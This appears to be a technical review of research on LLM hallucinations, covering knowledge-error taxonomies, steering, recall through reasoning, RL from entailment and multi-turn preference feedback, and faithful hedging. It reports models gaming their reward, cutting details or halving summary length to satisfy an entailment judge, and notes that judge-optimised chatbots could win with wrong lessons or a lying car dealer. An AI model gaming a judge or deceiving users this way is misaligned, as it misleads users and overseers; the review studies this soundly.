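*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two types because they call for different remedies. HK− errors occur because the model lacks the knowledge, so it needs a search engine or should decline to answer. HK+ errors occur even though the model has the knowledge, and a different prompt may be enough to fix them. The team tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, another set of general-knowledge questions.

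They collected six answers to each question, one by choosing the most probable token at each step and five by sampling. They classed the model as ignorant of the answer if all six were wrong, labeling its error HK−, and as knowing the answer if all six were right. They left out questions with both right and wrong answers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), an extension of this work, reports that these mixed questions always made up less than 6% of the total. On TriviaQA, the models knew about two thirds of the answers and failed all six times on about 30% of the questions. On Natural Questions, they knew about a third of the answers.

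The 2024 study produced HK+ errors by repeating the known questions with different prompts. The mildest prompt was a request for factual answers. Others added a persona, a story with typing errors about a weak student who only has to pass a test, or a few false answers to earlier questions. The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. The false answers caused the most errors, but even the request for factual answers led to errors on 4% to 12%. For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful.

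Most of the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of the original three, so the wording was not the only change. HACK replaced the false answers with ordinary-sounding requests, which human raters found fairly neutral, and still found errors on 4% to 11% of known questions. The errors also differed between models. On questions that two models both knew, their HK+ errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36, where 1 would mean identical sets.

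Simhi and colleagues then added another instruction to be factual. It corrected 9% to 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of HK− errors. This supports the distinction, though the selection of cases favors it. The model had already answered every HK+ question correctly six times under a different prompt, so almost any change of prompt has a good chance of restoring the correct answer. When the original prompt had already asked for factual answers, the added instruction was nearly a repetition, yet it still corrected 17% to 34% of the HK+ errors, so many of these errors seem to depend on incidental details of wording.

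### Steering as a check

HACK checks the sorting by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The team averaged the hidden states recorded at the end of correct answers (*F*) and of hallucinated ones (*H*), and changed each state **h** at selected points in the network:

**h**′ = **h** + α(*F* − *H*)

The number α sets how strongly the vector pushes the model away from states typical of hallucinations and towards those typical of correct answers. The vector contains no fact about the question, so if steering produces the right answer, the fact was presumably already in the model.

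On TriviaQA, steering corrected about 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. The difference appeared in all three models and with every type of prompt. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one with prompts, because any small disturbance might restore an answer that was recently very likely. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much the direction matters. The corrected HK− errors suggest that the six-answer test misses some knowledge, unless those corrections were lucky guesses.

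### Confident errors despite knowledge

Low confidence might help detect HK+ errors. HACK measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and how much sampled answers differ in meaning. None of these measures depends on whether the text expresses doubt. For each measure, the team chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from hallucinations.

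Between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors still counted as confident, which Simhi and colleagues call certainty misalignment. HK+ errors affected about 4% to 11% of known questions, so the confident ones affected at most about 5% of known questions.

These confident errors are unlikely to be noise. On Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41% on average, against 4% to 14% for random sets of HK+ errors of the same size. Confident errors also appeared in a Gemma model three times as large. Instruction tuning made confidence less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5, whereas about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

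Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain did well on hallucinations in general but poorly on confident errors. Probes did better, and a probe trained on extra examples of confident errors did best, though only by 1 to 5 points. Most users could not spot such an error from the answer alone.

### Two meanings of knowing

The two lines of work can classify the same question in opposite ways. If a model fails six times out of six, Simhi and colleagues count that as ignorance, but Gekhman and colleagues count it as full knowledge if a probe ranks the right answer above all the wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, the probe did this for about one in six of the questions that the models never answered correctly in 1,000 samples. HACK lists this issue among its limitations and suggests that future work could sort errors by internal representations instead.

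An HK+ error need not involve hidden knowledge, which is a difference between a model's hidden states and its outputs under the same prompt. In an HK+ error, the model answers wrongly under one prompt but correctly under another, so its outputs have already revealed what it knows. Six answers take little compute to generate and are a reasonable guide for someone deciding whether to rewrite a prompt or connect a search engine, but they are not enough to show that a fact is absent from the model. Because *Inside-Out* used one phrasing per question, some of the knowledge it found hidden might have appeared in the output under another phrasing.

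### Recall as the bottleneck

Two 2026 papers by Szpektor's collaborators, neither of which he co-wrote, take up that possibility. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using hidden states. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counts as known only if the model can also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail the reversed question of which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

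GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both since superseded, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they and the other leading models failed to recall about a quarter to a third. For Gemini-3-Pro, the gap between the most and least visited Wikipedia pages was 5 points in encoding but 21 points in recall. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly all models, but no harder when the models could choose the answer from a list. This matches the advantage of P(True) in *Inside-Out*, where recognizing an answer was also easier than producing it.

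Calderon and colleagues suggest that when a model's knowledge appears hidden, the model may need the right context to express it. Their definitions somewhat widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The original passage may also contain clues that help a model guess. Still, the definitions alone don't easily explain the differences by popularity and direction.

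When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The improvement is surprising because the questions require little reasoning.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised this number for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Reasoning therefore did more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely.

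Part of the effect came from extra computation. When the team replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on single answers was higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Real reasoning helped more, because the model also recalled related facts. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the team supplied facts from its own reasoning, including the earlier kings, with any statement of the answer removed.

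Facts recalled this way can be false. On the first set of questions, 41% of reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26% of those with an error. Question difficulty explains part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the team compared texts for the same question.

These results make it plausible that reasoning brings out some of the knowledge that *Inside-Out* measured, but the two studies used different models, and nobody has checked whether reasoning recovers the particular answers that a probe ranks first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another test of recall that needs no probe. The test gives the model only the first token of the right answer and lets it complete the rest, then compares the result with its completions from equally likely but wrong first tokens.

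## Training models on feedback and getting them to state their uncertainty

Prompts, probes and steering leave a model's weights unchanged, but Szpektor has also co-written papers on changing them through reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, each text gets a score, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. In the first paper the score comes from an entailment judge, and in the second it comes from preferences between conversations. In his more recent work, he accepts that some errors will remain and tries to make a model's wording show how sure the model is.

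### An entailment judge as the reward

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained summarising models with the NLI judge from TRUE. Their main dataset, XSum, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains details found nowhere else in the article, and earlier researchers had judged only about 20% of these summaries to be entailed by their source. A model that imitates these summaries therefore learns to add unsupported details.

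The team first trained T5 on these summaries in the ordinary way and then continued with reinforcement learning. For a summary *y* of an article *x*, the total reward is:

R = (1 − α) log P(entailment | *x*, *y*) + α log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)]

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning. The first term rises with the judge's confidence that the article entails the summary. The second lowers the reward for summaries that are much more probable under π than under π₀, which helps keep the model from losing its ability to summarise. A larger α keeps π closer to π₀.

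| XSum, T5 with 11 billion parameters | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge finds the summary entailed | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People find it supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People find that it covers the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The two trained models also differed in how randomly they sampled, so α doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Without reinforcement learning, removing from the training data the summaries that the judge rejected raised the share of summaries that people found supported to only 31.3%.

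Part of the improvement came from leaving out details. The team studied 60 cases in which the judge's verdict on a summary changed during training, and 27 of them involved a dropped detail. In one case, the model first wrote that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" and later wrote only that they had been arrested. Raters did not penalise this, although the summary no longer gave the reason for the arrest. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the originals, which earned a high reward because shorter summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

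The judge approved 95% of the best model's summaries, while people approved only 57%. Raters rejected 39 of 100 by majority vote, and 28 of those added a small detail, such as a name, number or job title. The judge had accepted most of these. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts stored in its own weights, since one of the added job titles was true but absent from the article. Training on a judge's feedback can't remove errors that the judge doesn't detect.

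### Preferences between whole conversations

For most tasks without a source text, developers use preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model *r* to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)))

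A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to get higher rewards, again with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The raters normally compare single responses. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) argue that this misjudges responses whose benefits appear later in the conversation. If a user's request lacks a detail the chatbot needs, an immediate answer looks more helpful than a clarifying question, and a rater who sees only that turn can't tell how the user would reply or how much better the next answer would be. The team therefore collects preferences between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt.

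They also drop the assumption that every conversation has one fixed score. Scores can't represent circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Instead, they treat training as a game between two policies, a policy being the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its replies. If P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that the judge prefers a conversation by π to one by π′, the goal is:

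π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

The goal is to find the policy that wins most often against its own strongest opponent. Two copies of one policy each win half the time, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above one half. The solution guarantees exactly one half, so the judge prefers no other policy to it. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play all three moves equally often.

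To keep the model's language close to that of a reference policy μ, normally the model before preference training, Shani and colleagues subtract α times the KL divergence between the two. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

### The MTPO update and its theorem

Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), repeatedly changes the probability of each reply *y* to a conversation so far, *x*:

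π_{t+1}(*y* | *x*) ∝ μ(*y* | *x*)^(αη) × π_t(*y* | *x*)^(1−αη) × e^(η*Q*(*x*, *y*))

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their sum. The first factor pulls the model towards the reference policy, and the second keeps it near its current policy π_t, so that no step is too large. The third raises the probability of replies that lead to preferred conversations, and the learning rate η sets how strong this effect is.

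*Q*(*x*, *y*) is the expected chance that the judge will prefer the finished conversation to another one by the same model, minus the penalty for drifting from μ, if the model replies *y* now and continues as usual. The other conversation starts from the beginning rather than from *x*, so the reply is evaluated against conversations that took a different course from the first turn.

Suppose the model and the reference both give a direct answer 80% of the time and ask a clarifying question 20% of the time, and *Q* is 0.45 for the answer and 0.70 for the question. With η = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e^0.45 ≈ 1.25 and 0.2 × e^0.70 ≈ 0.40. The question's probability rises from 20% to about 24%, although a rater who judged each turn separately might have marked it down.

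Shani and colleagues prove that the regularised game, with the penalty included, has exactly one equilibrium π*. If η is 2/(α(*t* + 2)) at step *t*, the policy satisfies:

KL(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ 32*HB*² / (α²(*t* + 1))

*H* is the number of turns and *B* is a limit on the size of *Q*. Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the bound. The bound is looser for longer conversations and for a weaker pull towards the reference. It applies to the latest policy, whereas many results on games cover only the average of all policies so far, which would be awkward to deploy as a language model.

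The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every reply in every possible conversation, and exact values of *Q*. With a language model, one network produces all the probabilities and another estimates the values from samples. The team's implementation also leaves out the explicit penalty for moving away from the current policy. The theorem is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained chatbot will reach the equilibrium.

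### A teacher and a car dealer

The main experiment, Education Dialogue, used conversations written by Google's Gemini in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. Each student prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion, but the teacher doesn't know in advance which one. The team trained one T5 model on the teacher's lines and another on the student's, then improved the teacher model with reinforcement learning. Gemini Ultra supplied the preference labels for this training, and a smaller model learned to predict them.

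The best version, MTPO-τ, computes its preferences with a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. This probably helps by making the sampled conversations more varied. The table gives the share of comparisons in which Gemini Ultra preferred MTPO-τ.

| MTPO-τ compared with | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the written conversations only | 91% | 96% |
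| Single-turn preference training | 72% | 95% |
| Reward-model training on whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

The single-turn method was a serious competitor because its judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. In another test, the team continued the conversation to its end from each of the two replies before comparing them. In 63% of cases, a different judge, Flan-T5, still preferred MTPO-τ to a model trained on those comparisons. Shani and colleagues point out that such comparisons become outdated as the policy changes during training.

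Whole-conversation feedback explains only part of MTPO's advantage over single-turn training. In the smaller model, reward-model training on whole conversations beat single-turn training in just 55% of comparisons, so most of the advantage behind MTPO's 72% win rate seems to come from its direct use of preferences. In the larger model, reward-model training on whole conversations won 82% of comparisons. But single-turn training had improved less on imitation there than in the smaller model, so MTPO's 95% win rate partly reflects a weak baseline.

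In the second environment, Car Dealer, the explicit reward is the price at which the model sells a car. MTPO roughly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on that price, although it was trained only on which of two conversations was better, as computed from the prices. Reinforcement learning on the price reached 58.4, while MTPO reached 57.1 with fresh comparisons and 58.6 with a preference model trained on stored ones. Using a reward model trained on stored comparisons led to 53.2.

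Neither environment used human preferences. Gemini Ultra both labelled the training data for Education Dialogue and graded the final models, so the 95% measures how well the teacher learned to match Gemini's preferences. Shani and colleagues say that this was the target. The judge's prompt specifies clarity, enthusiasm and participation, qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", and does not mention whether the teacher's facts are right. A lively lesson full of errors could win, as could a dealer who lied about the car, because MTPO optimises for what a judge prefers and rewards truth only to the extent that the judge checks it.

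Later researchers have kept whole-conversation feedback but changed the method. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a successor to MTPO that doesn't need its extra network for estimating values. Another survey, *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), lists several multi-turn versions of direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

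Feedback at the end of a conversation also has drawbacks. According to *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025), it adds noise when successive questions are mostly unrelated, and judging longer texts costs more. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) reports that whole-conversation methods produced small gains in product recommendation systems because they did not identify which turn had gone wrong. That paper did not test Shani's algorithm. Shani's two environments, a lesson and a sale, suit the approach unusually well because each has one goal throughout.

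### Matching words to uncertainty

A model may also be unsure of an answer and still state it flatly. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how often this happens. They split a response into assertions and sample 20 more responses to the same question. A judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash, marks whether each sample supports an assertion (0), contradicts it (1) or does neither (0.5), and the model's intrinsic confidence in the assertion is 1 minus the average mark. The same judge rates from 0 to 1 how decisively the response words the assertion. The response's faithfulness is then:

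F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If 12 samples support "Obama was born in 1961" and 8 contradict it, the confidence is 0.6. Stating the year flatly has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. "Possibly born in 1961" would score higher on faithfulness if the judge rated its decisiveness near 0.6. The judge's ratings correlate with people's at about 0.67, so a single score is approximate.

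The team scores a whole dataset by giving every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that is always fully decisive gets 0.5. Without special instructions, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets, and most rarely hedged even when their sampled answers conflicted. With the best of four simple requests to express uncertainty, they reached 0.50 to 0.62. Two methods designed to align confidence with accuracy made faithfulness much worse, with scores of 0.10 to 0.29.

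The remedy, also called MetaFaith, is a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes from a template. The prompt tells the model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human raters preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers produced with a simple request for uncertainty.

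| Faithfulness on PopQA, a set of factual questions | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging examples account for at least half the gain in each model. The description of self-awareness also contributes, but this doesn't show that the prompt gives a model better access to its own states.

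Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give a reason to doubt that hedges reliably reflect a model's confidence. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so they calculated the average confidence behind each hedge in 13 models. The averages barely differed between hedges. Within a task, their standard deviation averaged 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. A MetaFaith-style prompt reduced the differences further in all four models tested, from 29% to 13% in one Llama model. The prompts seem to make the wording more cautious overall without giving individual hedges a clearer meaning.

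Training may work better. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models to match their hedges to their sampled answers, without trying to make those answers more accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu, Szpektor and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The model gives each sentence a confidence score and gets a higher reward when the scores match how consistent its samples are. It also predicts what share of its scores will match. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those where this prediction was accurate. A second model then turns the scores into hedges.

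On a revised faithfulness measure, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, without losing accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which are no longer the newest models in their lines, scored 0.61 and 0.70 even with MetaFaith prompts. In the same paper, these prompts lowered the two small models' accuracy by three to four points.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

Szpektor's co-author Gal Yona makes the general case for this approach with Geva and Matias in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which proposes counting only confident errors as hallucinations. A model that must avoid all errors has to abstain whenever it is unsure. If it is 60% confident in each of a group of answers and 60% of them are right, abstaining withholds those as well as the wrong ones. A model that hedges can give all the answers and let the user decide which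 to check.

They use a simulated model to estimate how many correct answers are lost by abstaining. The model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. To lower its error rate to 5%, it must withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, it would still withhold about 28%.

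Hedging helps only if people can use it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and unprompted hedging distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). In a user study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges placed exactly on a model's errors cut acceptance of those errors from 59% to 34%. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty had no significant effect. Some of these hedges fell on correct statements, and acceptance of correct and incorrect statements dropped by similar amounts, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

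The most serious objection to the proposal is that even perfectly faithful wording leaves the errors a model makes consistently. In the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30, which would be a confidence of about 0.97 by MetaFaith's measure. To be faithful, it would have to state the wrong town with almost no hedge, and users who had learned to trust its hedges would have less reason to check. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix. But the probe picked the right town from those same 30 answers, so at least some of these mistakes are not due to missing knowledge. Yona and colleagues accept that better probes might reduce the problem, but doubt that one truth signal covers the long tail of rare facts.
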